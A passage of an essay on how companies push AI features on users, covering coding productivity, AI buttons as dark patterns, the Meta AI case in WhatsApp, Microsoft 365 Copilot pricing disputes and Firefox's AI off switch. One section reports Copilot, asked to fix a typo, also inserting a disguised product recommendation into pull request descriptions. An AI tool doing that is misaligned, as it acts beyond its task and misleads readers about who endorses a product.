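|---|---|---|
| Code completion alone | 36% | 10% |
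| Completion and agents | 180% | 30% |

Completion alone increased lines of code by 228 percent. A company that counted lines would therefore report an effect more than 20 times as large as one that counted releases. Like lines of code, the acceptance rate and retained characters measure an early stage of development. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference between lines and releases to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Eastwood adds in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate how agents that work unsupervised affect releases, because those agents can't release software directly. The 30 percent therefore leaves out any indirect contribution they make.

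Releases are an imperfect measure as well, since one release may contain much more than another. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from how much people used the software. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of apps in their first three months did not. Perhaps many of the new apps are poor, or users need longer to find them. Either way, programmers now write code much faster, but the people who use software have so far benefited much less.

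### Promotional text in pull requests

In March 2026, a colleague of Zach Manson, a developer in Melbourne, asked Copilot to correct a typo in a pull request. Copilot corrected it and also added a recommendation to the pull request's description to start Copilot tasks from Raycast, a search tool for Mac and Windows. TechSpot (2026) reports that the same text appeared in more than 11,000 pull requests and that similar messages promoted other tools. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Is Now Injecting Ads Into Pull Requests On GitHub* cites an estimate of 1.5 million from the news site Neowin, but that figure includes messages about several products.

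GitHub switched off the messages on 30 March, the day the story spread. Martin Woodward, a GitHub vice president, confirmed that Copilot had been inserting "product tips", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026). Microsoft blamed a "programming logic issue" and did not call the tips advertisements. Notebookcheck reports that Raycast denied having any marketing deal with Microsoft and that GitHub said it had no plans for advertising on the site.

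The denials may all be true. Perhaps no money changed hands, and a bug may explain why the tips appeared where they did. But somebody wrote them, and they encouraged people to use Copilot more. Manson objected most to Copilot's ability to rewrite other people's descriptions. Colleagues reading the altered description could easily have thought that its author was recommending the product. The tip was therefore a disguised advertisement, an established type of dark pattern, whether or not anyone intended it to appear there. GitHub's quick reversal limited the harm.

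A few months later, GitHub reversed a less deceptive addition. On 20 July 2026, it released Code Quality, a code-checking service that, when turned on, also made Copilot review every pull request automatically. Users said that adding a reviewer should be their choice. On 7 August, GitHub (2026) announced that it had removed this default and turned off automatic reviews for projects that already had them. Many teams short of reviewers would want the feature, but before the change, every automatic review added to Copilot's usage whether or not anyone had asked for it.

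## AI buttons added to existing apps

In 2024, AI buttons began to appear in apps that people had installed for other reasons, such as taking notes, reading PDFs or messaging friends. Many of these apps update themselves, so an assistant could appear without the user having chosen it. Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025), in *Imposing AI*, argue that companies redesigned their interfaces to make people use AI, and that many of the redesigns match known deceptive patterns.

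### Ninety screenshots

From September 2024, the three researchers saved a screenshot and a description of every AI-related change they noticed in their own software. They also asked colleagues, friends and family for examples, and asked publicly on Mastodon. In four months they collected 90 examples from 53 interfaces, including products by Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Adobe. They included a change only if the company presented it as AI and the product had previously worked without generative AI.

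The researchers grouped examples that seemed to use the same strategy and gave them tags such as "takes up space", "magic" and "unremovable". They then reviewed the whole collection to check that they could apply the tags reliably. They compared the strategies with Gray and colleagues' hierarchy of dark patterns only after this check.

Beignon and colleagues warn that their collection is not representative because it reflects the apps they use every day, most of them American. They therefore give no counts or percentages. The collection is probably also biased because people who answer a call for examples of new AI features are likely to send the ones that annoyed them. It is good evidence that a design existed, but not of how common it was. It doesn't cover how users reacted, which the researchers leave to future work.

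### Five ways to push a feature

| Strategy | Examples | Matching types in Gray's hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence | Notion's toolbar, Acrobat's repeated buttons | Visual prominence, nagging |
| Privileged position | Snapchat's pinned assistant | False hierarchy |
| Interference with other tasks | Notion's space bar, WhatsApp's search bar | Adding steps |
| Defaults and weak refusals | Notion's AI summaries, "maybe later" buttons | Bad defaults |
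| Language of magic and assistants | Sparkle icons, names like "Copilot" | Emotional or sensory manipulation, cuteness |

In Notion, a program for notes and databases, AI features took up nearly a third of the toolbar. When someone selected text, the AI buttons appeared closest to the cursor. Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in six places: the left toolbar, the right toolbar, the menu bar, a tooltip, a prompt, and a button that appeared when someone selected text. Adobe Photoshop opened with a pop-up about generative AI, and people who closed it got a tooltip about the same feature. By contrast, users of the social network X had to go through five steps to find the setting that stops it from training AI on their data.

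Snapchat showed its assistant as a chat in the user's chat list. Other chats move down the list when nobody writes in them, but the assistant stayed at the top. Users could not remove it even if they had never written to it.

Some AI features interfered with other tasks. Pressing the space bar in Notion could open the AI assistant, while every other command needed a slash, which people seldom type by accident. Qwant, a French search engine, put a large box of AI-generated text above its results, so users had to scroll further to reach them. WhatsApp's search bar, which people had used to find contacts and old conversations, also began to accept questions for Meta AI.

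Other AI features were on by default. Every new Notion database came with an AI summary field. Users could delete any other field, but the menu only let them "ignore" this one. Strava, an app for recording runs and bike rides, added AI comments on people's activities with no way to turn them off. YouTube began dubbing videos automatically, and as far as the researchers could tell, viewers could only turn this off one video at a time. When apps let people decline an AI feature, they often labeled that option "maybe later".

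The last strategy is to present AI as magic or as a helpful colleague. Many companies mark AI features with a sparkle and a purple gradient, or give them names such as "Copilot" and "Companion". Beignon and colleagues argue that this encourages people to expect too much and makes poor results seem like the user's fault. The user may think the magic trick needs another try, or the assistant needs better instructions.

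Some of these matches with Gray's hierarchy are looser than others. Researchers have mostly used "adding steps" for privacy settings that companies make hard to reach, which is much worse than making users scroll past a box. Cuteness was already a doubtful type of dark pattern.

The examples have also aged. Part of the collection was already obsolete when Beignon and colleagues submitted their paper, and one of their examples of nagging was Skype, which Microsoft closed in May 2025. The Notion, Acrobat and Snapchat examples show how those apps looked around the end of 2024, and a company can quickly rearrange a toolbar. Meta later made the assistant more prominent in WhatsApp, and that history is much better documented because competition authorities investigated it.

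### The Meta AI button in WhatsApp

Meta began adding its assistant to WhatsApp in the European Union in March 2025. Italy's competition authority opened a case on 22 July (AGCM, 2025). Its decision describes two entry points: a circular icon in shifting colors and the words "Ask Meta AI" in the search bar. At the time, users could not remove either one, even if they added ChatGPT to WhatsApp as a contact.

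AGCM suspected illegal tying, which means using a dominant product in one market to push another product. About 90 percent of Italians used WhatsApp every month. In *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta* (2025), AGCM said that Meta might be "imposing" its chatbot on users, a word Beignon and colleagues also used. It also worried about lock-in, because the assistant's answers seemed to become more useful as it gathered information about a person. People who started using Meta AI because it was already in WhatsApp might then find it hard to switch.

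By November, AGCM (2025) had found two more entry points: an "Ask" button inside the search bar and an "Ask Meta AI" option for anyone forwarding a message. Meta had also changed its terms for businesses on 15 October to ban other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp. Chatbots already on WhatsApp could stay until 15 January 2026. AGCM considered two emergency measures, suspending the ban and stopping Meta from making its own assistant more visible or accessible at rivals' expense. AGCM's *Meta AI* (2025), a press release of 24 December, announces an order to suspend the ban but no measure on visibility.

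After that, the dispute was mostly about rival chatbots. The European Commission had opened its own case in December, covering the European Economic Area except Italy. In March 2026, Meta let rival chatbots back in for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee as bad as the ban. In April, the Commission extended its case to Italy, and AGCM then dropped its own (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*).

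On 9 June, the European Commission announced that Meta had five working days to readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp on the old terms, free of charge (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal against this "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a service for free that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order runs until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. The full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

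A case that began with a button users could not remove has therefore led to an order about other companies' chatbots. The order helps people who want to use ChatGPT in WhatsApp, but not those who want no chatbot there. AGCM closed its case without deciding whether the button was legal, and the Commission has not finished its investigation. Even a ruling against Meta might not help people who dislike the button, since competition law is mainly about whether rivals get a fair chance.

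### Why companies push AI features

The Italian case also produced some rare direct evidence of motive. AGCM (2025) draws on Meta's investor call of 30 April 2025, in which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company would focus for at least a year on building the assistant and reaching a very large number of users, and make money from it later. Meta reported about a billion monthly users of Meta AI and said that WhatsApp had the strongest usage of all its apps. Zuckerberg also doubted that people would use several assistants for the same kind of activity. If he is right, the assistant people try first has a large advantage.

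Meta's competitors also see distribution as a competitive advantage. An internal OpenAI document from June 2025 lists several reasons for offering ChatGPT in WhatsApp, some about reaching people who would find it convenient there and another to "counter Meta's distribution advantage". Mistral, a French AI company, told AGCM that access to entry points is a key competitive factor and compared it to the advantage of being the default web browser.

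Meta gains data as well as users. It has said that it trains its models on people's questions to Meta AI, but not on private messages between friends unless someone shares them with the assistant. Users can fill in a form to object.

In November 2025, between 500,000 and 1 million people a day used Meta AI on WhatsApp in Italy (AGCM published only the range). The app had an estimated 37 million users there, so between 1 and 3 percent of the people who had the button used the assistant on a typical day. This is compatible with a billion monthly users, because a monthly count includes anyone who opened the assistant once. Neither figure shows how many people opened it by mistake.

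Zuckerberg's remarks are strong evidence of Meta's motives but very weak evidence about a company like Notion, and for most other companies the motives are inferred. Beignon and colleagues suggest that companies have to justify enormous investments in AI, want to appear innovative, and use AI features to support higher prices. They cite Microsoft, which in January 2025 announced price increases of 30 percent for family subscriptions to Microsoft 365 and 43 percent for personal ones. These motives are plausible, but Beignon and colleagues deliberately did not study what companies or designers intended, and they accept that some may have wanted to make AI accessible to new people.

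### How wide should the definition be?

Beignon and colleagues acknowledge that these designs are not deceptive in the usual sense. People know they are using AI and don't suffer immediate harm, such as an unintended purchase. The researchers describe the aim as "enforced adoption". Such designs can still be dark patterns, but only if they leave someone worse off.

Beignon and colleagues are most concerned about environmental harm. They judge the designs by collective welfare and argue that more AI use means more electricity and water use and more carbon emissions. This may be a good reason to use less AI, but it is a poor test of a design, because the harm depends on how much people use a feature. A useful, honestly presented and popular feature with a clear off switch would do more environmental damage than an irritating button that everybody ignores.

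They also adopt the approach of a 2020 study by Linda Di Geronimo and others, which counted a design as dark if it seemed to benefit the app instead of the user. By that standard, 95 percent of 240 popular mobile apps contained dark patterns, with an average of seven each. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, objects that the definition makes some sense for paid products but fits free ones poorly. A free app has to benefit its maker, usually through advertising and data, or it would not exist. American consumer law applies a narrower test, whether a design is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and annoying people is not enough to violate it.

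Dickinson does not discuss AI buttons, but the argument applies quite well to Snapchat. One row in a list of chats might be a fair exchange for a free messaging app, much like an advertisement. The argument is less convincing for Photoshop, whose users pay a subscription. It also assumes that people who dislike the exchange can leave. Someone in Italy who gives up WhatsApp loses touch with a lot of people, so what Meta puts on the screen matters more.

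### Features have to be shown to be found

The most natural defence of AI buttons is that people can't benefit from a feature they haven't noticed. This was also the original argument for the Office Assistant. It is a good reason for a company to announce a new tool, but it doesn't settle how many times the company may do so.

Horvitz's rule gives a rough estimate of when a banner announcing a new AI tool is worth showing. In this invented example, 5 percent of an app's users would want the tool, and it would save each of them 10 minutes in total. The banner takes 3 seconds to dismiss. Each time it appears, half of the interested people who see it dismiss it without reading it. The banner is worth showing if the chance that it persuades the person seeing it to use the tool is higher than 3 / (600 + 3), or about 0.5 percent.

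| Banner | Chance that it wins over someone who has dismissed all the earlier ones | Better for users |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | Show it |
| Second | 1.3% | Show it |
| Third | 0.6% | Show it |
| Fourth | 0.3% | Stop |

The chance falls because each refusal makes it more likely that the person doesn't want the tool. With these numbers, helping people discover the tool justifies three banners but not a fourth. A company that also gains each time it shows a banner would show more of them.

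A permanent, visible toolbar button bothers users far less than a banner because nobody has to dismiss it, so it is acceptable even if only a small minority will ever use it.

### Which examples hold up

On that basis, prominence alone is not a dark pattern. Notion's AI buttons took up space that other tools could have used, and moving a familiar button is irritating, but people could see what the buttons were and ignore them. Acrobat's six entry points are clutter, but they amount to nagging only if the prompts come back after people dismiss them. Photoshop's pop-up and tooltip would be excusable if they appeared once, but much less so if they appeared every week.

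The sparkle icon is also a weak example of a dark pattern. Despite its associations with magic, companies now use it so widely that it works as a label, which helps people avoid AI features as well as find them. Qwant's wording is harder to defend because it called its AI answers "flash" responses, although they appeared long after the ordinary results. That description was misleading, even if users found out within seconds.

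Like the invented summary button next to "Undo", Notion's space bar shortcut is a dark pattern only if the company noticed that people were opening the assistant by accident and kept the shortcut to get the extra launches. Otherwise it is an antipattern, though it is convenient for people who use the assistant all day.

An AI feature that returns after every "Maybe later" pressures people to agree. Dickinson discusses a similar prompt on Instagram, which asks people to turn on notifications and offers only "Not Now" and "OK". He considers it borderline, because someone who keeps getting the question may conclude that they have to agree. A company that wanted a real answer could add a "Never" button.

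The strongest examples are the AI features that users could not refuse. Snapchat kept its assistant at the top of the chat list, where any other unused chat would have sunk, and Notion's AI summary was the only field that users could not delete. These exceptions meet both of Caragay and colleagues' conditions. Users had learned what to expect from the rest of the screen, so no catalogue of standard designs is needed to establish their expectations. The exceptions also helped the companies and took some space and control from users. They are dark patterns, though minor ones. Strava's comments are too if users still cannot turn them off, while automatic dubbing at least helps viewers who don't speak the original language.

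WhatsApp is the most serious case. Meta's interest in the number of users is documented, people could not remove the icon, and few could easily leave the app. The harm to each person is still small, perhaps a mistaken tap or a question that ends up as training data. A setting to remove the icon was technically possible, as Microsoft showed with SwiftKey's Bing button.

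## Copilot in Windows and in Microsoft 365 subscriptions

Microsoft added Copilot to Windows 11 at no extra charge. It also added Copilot to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, and raised the subscription's price. Many users disliked both changes. Microsoft has since voluntarily removed some Copilot buttons from Windows, but it is defending the subscription change against an Australian lawsuit and investigations in Britain and Italy.

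### Copilot buttons in Windows 11

Microsoft launched Copilot for consumers in 2023 and later added Copilot buttons to the small programs that come with Windows. Notepad, a plain text editor that many people like for its simplicity, got a colorful Copilot logo near the top right corner. Photos got an "Ask Copilot" button. In Snipping Tool, which takes screenshots, a Copilot button appeared when someone selected part of the screen with the Quick markup option turned on. Users could turn off the logo in Notepad but not the button in Snipping Tool, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft removes the Copilot branding throughout Notepad* (2026).

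More AI features seemed to be coming. At the end of 2025, Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, said Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS", an operating system in which AI carries out tasks for the user. PC Gamer's *Microsoft is removing Copilot branding from Photos, Notepad, and more* complained that AI tools were being pushed on people who had not asked for them.

On 20 March 2026, Davuluri published *Our commitment to Windows quality*, an open letter to people who test early versions of Windows. The letter committed Microsoft to "reducing unnecessary Copilot entry points". It named Snipping Tool, Photos, Notepad and Widgets, a panel of news and weather. Most of the letter concerned other complaints, such as forced updates and a slow File Explorer.

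The table compares the four programs before the letter and after Microsoft's *Windows quality update* (2026), a progress report of 1 May.

| Program | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Snipping Tool | Copilot button that users could not turn off | Button removed |
| Photos | "Ask Copilot" button | Button removed |
| Notepad | Copilot logo that users could turn off | Same AI tools under the label "Writing Tools" |
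| Widgets | On Davuluri's list | Not among the AI changes Microsoft reported |

Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding in Notepad for Windows 11 for everyone* (2026) describes the change from "Copilot" to "Writing Tools" as just a rename. The button still opens tools that rewrite text, summarize it or change its tone. But the new name is an improvement because it describes what the button does. "Copilot" could mean a chatbot, a key on the keyboard or a programming tool.

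Microsoft also renamed the section of Notepad's settings that contains the off switch from "AI features" to "Advanced features", according to Neowin's *Microsoft begins removing Copilot from Windows 11 apps*. The switch conveniently turns off all the AI tools at once. But while the button is now easier to understand, the switch is harder to find, because someone who wants to get rid of AI will probably look for the word "AI".

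By May, Microsoft was also withdrawing Copilot from its Xbox consoles, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026). Copilot remains part of Windows, and new laptops still have a key for it.

These buttons were mostly clutter. People could see what they were and easily ignore them. The one in Snipping Tool comes closest to a dark pattern because users could not remove it. Still, some people must have found it handy, since it makes sense to ask an assistant about an error message on the screen. They now have to take the screenshot to Copilot themselves. An off switch would have suited both them and the people who didn't want the button, and Microsoft had already built one for Notepad.

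### Why a text editor needed a Copilot logo

Rob Helm, an analyst who has followed Microsoft for over 25 years, offers an explanation in *Windows 11 To Get a 2026 AI Tax Break* (2026). He describes an "AI tax" that required every product group to spend money, engineers' time and screen space on AI features, partly because Microsoft believed that these would help convince investors that its enormous spending on AI could pay off. Windows suffered more than most products, since people mainly want an operating system to be fast and stay out of their way.

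Helm suggests two reasons for the retreat. A faulty update early in 2026 broke many PCs, and Microsoft had to recall it twice. Then holiday sales figures showed that AI features had not helped sell new PCs.

Helm's account is that of an informed outsider, and he cites no internal documents. But it fits the extended version of Horvitz's rule, because a team that must show it contributes to the AI strategy gains from adding a new button even when hardly anyone wants it.

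On its October 2025 results call, Microsoft told investors that its Copilot products had 150 million monthly users and that AI features across all its products had 900 million. The second figure is six times the first, so how popular Microsoft's AI appears depends heavily on what counts as using it.

### What Microsoft told its subscribers

Microsoft first tried the new subscriptions in Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft 365 Personal and Family Plans Get New Copilot Features*. The Australian launch is the best documented, because the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) later took Microsoft to court over it. Prices in this part are in Australian dollars.

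| Plan | Old price per year | Price with Copilot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | $109 | $159 | $50 |
| Family | $139 | $179 | $40 |

ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), the document that opened the case, sets out what subscribers with automatic renewal received:

1. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft published a blog post announcing that the plans would include Copilot and that prices would rise at each subscriber's next renewal.
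2. Over the next three months, it emailed about 2.7 million subscribers, at least 30 days before they were due to renew. It told them the new price and said it would charge this unless they canceled or turned off recurring billing.
3. Seven days before renewal, it sent a second email, which again gave canceling as the way to avoid the new price.
4. If the subscriber did nothing, the plan renewed with Copilot at the higher price.

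Subscribers could also switch to "Classic" versions of both plans, which kept the existing apps and the old price but left out Copilot. Microsoft didn't mention these versions in either email or in the blog post. To find them, a subscriber had to select "Cancel subscription" on the subscriptions page of their Microsoft account, and the offer appeared on the next page. Someone who intended to keep using Word would have had little reason to look there.

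The ACCC gives the example of a person who bought a Personal plan for $109 on 19 April 2024. Microsoft's first email arrived on 9 January 2025 and the second on 13 April. According to the second email, the subscriber had to cancel at least two days before renewal, which left about four days to act. Microsoft charged $159 on 19 April.

The Family plan covers up to six people, but Microsoft allows only the subscription's owner to use Copilot. A household of six paid $40 more a year for an assistant that five of its members could not use. Microsoft also limited the owner's monthly use, though it expected the limit to be enough for most people.

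When Microsoft (2025) announced the worldwide launch on 16 January, it did mention the Classic plans, but in a sentence near the end, well after suggestions for using Copilot to write recipes and make holiday slideshows. Microsoft also announced a setting to disable Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. This helps people who dislike the assistant, but someone who turns it off still pays for it. The instructions on Microsoft's support page for changing to Classic went through "Cancel subscription", so even people who knew about the cheaper plan had to start canceling to get it.

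In the same announcement, Microsoft said that most of its 84 million consumer subscribers would now have access to Copilot. That figure includes people whether or not they use the feature, and automatic renewals keep it high.

### The Australian case

The ACCC sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court on 27 October 2025. It alleges that Microsoft falsely led subscribers to believe that they had to accept Copilot and pay more to keep their subscription, and that their only alternative was to cancel.

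The ACCC also alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plans to increase the uptake of Copilot, knowing that many consumers were skeptical of it. If the court agrees, this will be an unusually clear example of a company hiding an option to improve a usage metric. The Concise Statement cites no internal evidence for the allegation. But the ACCC could win without proving the motive, because Australian law doesn't require proof that a company meant to mislead anyone.

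Annual subscribers paid $40 or $50 more, and monthly subscribers paid $48 or $60 more over a year. If all 2.7 million had renewed, Microsoft would have received an extra $108 million to $162 million a year. Customers lost less than this, because some wanted Copilot and others would have ignored the cheaper Classic plan. If one in ten would have chosen Classic (a hypothetical share), those subscribers lost between $11 million and $16 million a year.

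On 6 November 2025, ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft (2025) apologized. It admitted that it could have been clearer about the plan without AI and emailed subscribers to explain their options. Those who switched to Classic by 31 December could get a refund of the price difference, starting from their first renewal after 30 November 2024. Subscribers who did nothing stayed on the more expensive plan without a refund, so the default still favored Microsoft. *Microsoft's Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action* (Willing, 2025) reported faults in the refund process on the first day.

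Microsoft is nevertheless contesting the case. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, Microsoft accepts that it raised the prices, sent the emails with the wording the ACCC quotes, and didn't mention Classic in them. The dispute is about whether the emails had to mention Classic.

The ACCC's complaint is about what Microsoft told people when it raised the price. Microsoft's most ambitious argument is that new features are the essence of subscription software, so Copilot was one more improvement of the kind subscribers had always received and didn't need separate consent. The argument has some merit, since subscribers don't expect to approve every change to Excel, but Maddocks points out that it doesn't answer the complaint.

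Microsoft also describes Classic as a "retention offer", a temporary deal for customers who are about to leave. Such offers are common, and few people would expect a phone company to advertise the discount it gives to callers who threaten to cancel. Classic also had disadvantages, since it would get no further AI-related updates and Microsoft planned to discontinue it eventually. But a typical retention offer is a special discount, while Classic gave subscribers the product they already had at the price they already paid. Microsoft's January 2025 announcement also presented it as one of several options for customers with different needs and budgets, which doesn't sound like an offer meant for people who were leaving.

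Microsoft also argues that subscribers could have found out about the cheaper plan. It points to a line in its first email inviting them to learn how to manage or cancel their subscription, and to the blog post and support article of January 2025. The line in the email did not indicate that a cheaper plan existed. The January articles came too late for anyone who had already renewed, and people who had just received an email about their choices had no obvious reason to search for more. Finally, Microsoft argues that its Australian subsidiary is only a reseller and should not be liable for messages that the American parent wrote.

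Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty in court. Australian courts consider a message's overall impression on an ordinary reader, and omitting a fact can be misleading if people would reasonably expect to be told it. The court had not ruled when Maddocks published its analysis on 20 July 2026.

The Classic plan was hidden well enough to count as a dark pattern even if Microsoft wins the case. People expect to learn from a renewal notice how to keep what they have, but Microsoft left that out, benefiting itself at their expense. Microsoft admits the facts this judgment depends on.

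### Italy and Britain

The Italian Competition Authority (2026), which had earlier investigated the Meta AI button in WhatsApp, opened a case against Microsoft on 26 June. It suspects that Microsoft gave consumers too little information, in fragments, and moved them to the more expensive plan by default. The way Microsoft communicated the change may count as "aggressive", a legal term for practices that unduly restrict consumers' freedom of choice. Microsoft said it would cooperate and was committed to complying with Italian consumer law (Segreti, *Italy regulator probes Microsoft over Microsoft 365 price hike*).

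Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced its own investigation on 29 July, two days after opening it. British subscribers got Copilot free for the rest of their current term, then moved to the higher price at renewal unless they chose another plan or canceled. An annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). As in Australia, subscribers could try the assistant before they had to pay more, but such a trial is fair only if they know that it will end in a higher price and that they can return to a plan without Copilot.

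The CMA is examining whether Microsoft told customers this clearly before they renewed. It has made no finding, according to its official case page, *Microsoft* (2026). It planned to gather evidence until December and publish an update by the end of 2026. Reuters' *UK regulator investigates whether Microsoft misled personal and family customers* reports that the CMA supports the adoption of AI but believes customers need clear and timely information.

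Microsoft could be fined in Britain. Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* notes that the CMA can now fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court. *CMA launches consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*, from TLT, another law firm, says only that the CMA may be able to use this power in this case. That caution seems justified, because the CMA gained the power in April 2025 but Microsoft began changing the plans in January of that year.

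After an earlier investigation, the CMA reported that Microsoft had agreed to change how it automatically renewed Xbox subscriptions.

### Which laws cover which designs

No general law against dark patterns applies to all software. Regulators use several laws, most of them written with other problems in mind.

The laws against misleading consumers are the oldest and broadest that apply here. In Australia, the ACCC relies on a general ban on misleading conduct and on specific bans on false statements about price, whether a customer needs something, and the customer's rights. The maximum penalty for each breach of the specific bans is the greater of $50 million and three times the benefit to the company. If the court cannot determine the benefit, it uses 30 percent of the company's turnover during the breach in place of three times the benefit. European and British law similarly prohibits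 leaving out information that consumers need to decide on a purchase or contract.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act seems to address dark patterns more directly. It bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store what users post and make it public. Notepad and Word are not platforms in this sense. The article also excludes any practice that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, so a misleading renewal email would fall outside it even if a platform had sent it.

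The planned Digital Fairness Act is supposed to fill some of these gaps with rules on dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The European Commission's 2026 work program scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a text, so the Act will come too late to decide the present cases. Britain expects to have new subscription rules sooner, in spring 2027.

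In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices as well as unfair ones. An omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, and price nearly always does. A separate 2010 law requires companies that sell subscriptions online to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made canceling difficult. Adobe has settled with the Department of Justice for $150 million over its cancellation fees, TLT reports. Like the Microsoft 365 cases, both were about money that people paid for subscriptions.

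| Law | Hidden Classic plan | Unwanted Copilot button |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on misleading consumers (Australia, EU, UK, US) | Covered if the messages misled people | Covered only if its label or description misleads |
| Ban on aggressive practices (EU, UK) | Possibly covered, as Italy suspects | Covered only if it pressures people into a purchase or contract |
| Article 25 of the Digital Services Act | Not covered | Not covered in Windows or Word |
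| US law on online subscriptions | Possibly covered | Not covered |
| Competition law | Not the main concern | Possibly covered if it shuts out rivals |

### Why the button is harder to prosecute

The ACCC can show that Microsoft misled subscribers by comparing an email that presented canceling as the way to avoid the higher price with the page that offered the old plan, called Classic, at the old price. A court can see the conflict without a theory of manipulation. Each person's loss can also be calculated exactly. An annual Personal subscriber who would have switched to Classic lost $50 a year. The refund offer may provide some evidence of what people would have chosen, since Microsoft knows how many switched after it finally told them about the plan.

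A prosecutor would find none of this in Snipping Tool's Copilot button. It opened Copilot, as its label promised, and nobody had to click it or pay for it. Users lost a little space and attention, but small losses can add up. Suppose a button wastes one second of each user's time a day. Each user would lose about six minutes a year, worth roughly $3 at $30 an hour. Across 2.7 million users, that would be about $8 million a year, not far below the estimate of what subscribers lost through the hidden plan. But no one would go to court over $3, and a company could reasonably answer that the button saved other people more time than it wasted.

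A law that banned such buttons would also keep useful features from people who want them, and courts are poorly suited to judging design details such as the size of an icon in Notepad. A law requiring companies to let users turn off added AI features would be easier to apply, because an inspector can check whether the switch exists. It would have required a change to the button in Snipping Tool but not to the one in Notepad.

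Competition law may provide something similar for some of Microsoft's products. The CMA is considering whether to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA set rules for how the company behaves. According to TLT, one of the CMA's concerns is that bundling and default settings may limit customers' choice. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records a proposed decision on 16 October to confer that status, and the CMA has until February 2027 to make it final. Any resulting rules would protect organizations that buy Microsoft's software, and would apply to a Copilot button only if it restricted their choice of products.

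## Firefox's switch for turning AI off

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has already built the kind of off switch that such a law would require, after its own users pushed it to. On 16 December 2025, the new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, wrote that Firefox would "evolve into a modern AI browser". The same post, quoted in *New Mozilla CEO* (2025), said that people should always be able to turn AI off easily, but many users were angry anyway. One wrote an open letter on Reddit arguing that Firefox didn't need AI and should fix its broken functions. Enzor-DeMeo replied that an AI "kill switch" would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, PhoneArena reports.

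In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) admits that he deserved the backlash and says he was also getting annoyed at seeing AI pop up everywhere.

### What the switch covers

The switch came with Firefox 148, which Mozilla began releasing for computers on 24 February. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists five features that people can manage separately:

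- translation of web pages
- descriptions of images in PDFs, for people who cannot see them
- suggested names and contents for groups of tabs
- key points from a page, shown before the user opens the link
- a chatbot in the sidebar

A master switch called "Block AI enhancements" hides all of these and stops the pop-ups that promote them. It also blocks any generative AI features Mozilla adds later. Someone who wants only translation can block everything and then turn translation back on. In Gmail, by contrast, people can't get rid of Gemini without losing their inbox tabs.

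The label is slightly awkward, because people have to turn the switch on to turn AI off. According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, the switch doesn't affect older kinds of machine learning that rank or personalize things, or websites, search engines and extensions that use outside AI services. Someone who turns it on will still see AI answers when searching with Google.

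Mozilla promises that these choices will survive updates. The master switch also covers future features, so users should only have to refuse once. Clippy, by contrast, sometimes came back after people had turned it off.

The master switch for blocking AI is off by default, so Firefox can offer AI features to people who never asked for them. Some users wanted Mozilla to leave all AI features off by default instead. The more intrusive features, however, are opt-in. People have to turn on the sidebar chatbot and choose a provider, according to Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*. They also have to open Smart Window themselves. It is a test version of an assistant that can read open tabs and browsing history with permission. Smart Window was still opt-in in late October, when it gained form-filling and website monitoring, as Mendes (2026) reports in *Firefox’s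 Smart Window gets form autofill and website monitoring*. This division is sensible because an unwanted tab suggestion is a minor annoyance, while an assistant that reads someone's browsing history should run only if they agree to it first.

### One percent

Enzor-DeMeo writes that "almost nobody used" the switch. In the months after the launch, about 1 percent of users turned AI off completely, and 3 percent turned off specific features. The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* puts Firefox's audience at around 200 million people a month, so these groups would be about 2 million and 6 million people.

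The Next Web concludes that people wanted the option but did not want to use it. This assumes the people who demanded the switch are the ones who left it alone. The two million people who used it could easily include everyone who complained on Reddit, so perhaps most of those who complained did use it.

The other 96 percent may be content with the AI features, or at least not bothered by them. They may dislike the features but never get around to opening the settings. Or they may not know that the switch exists. A simple formula shows why the 1 percent figure cannot settle this:

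**share who block AI = w × k × b**

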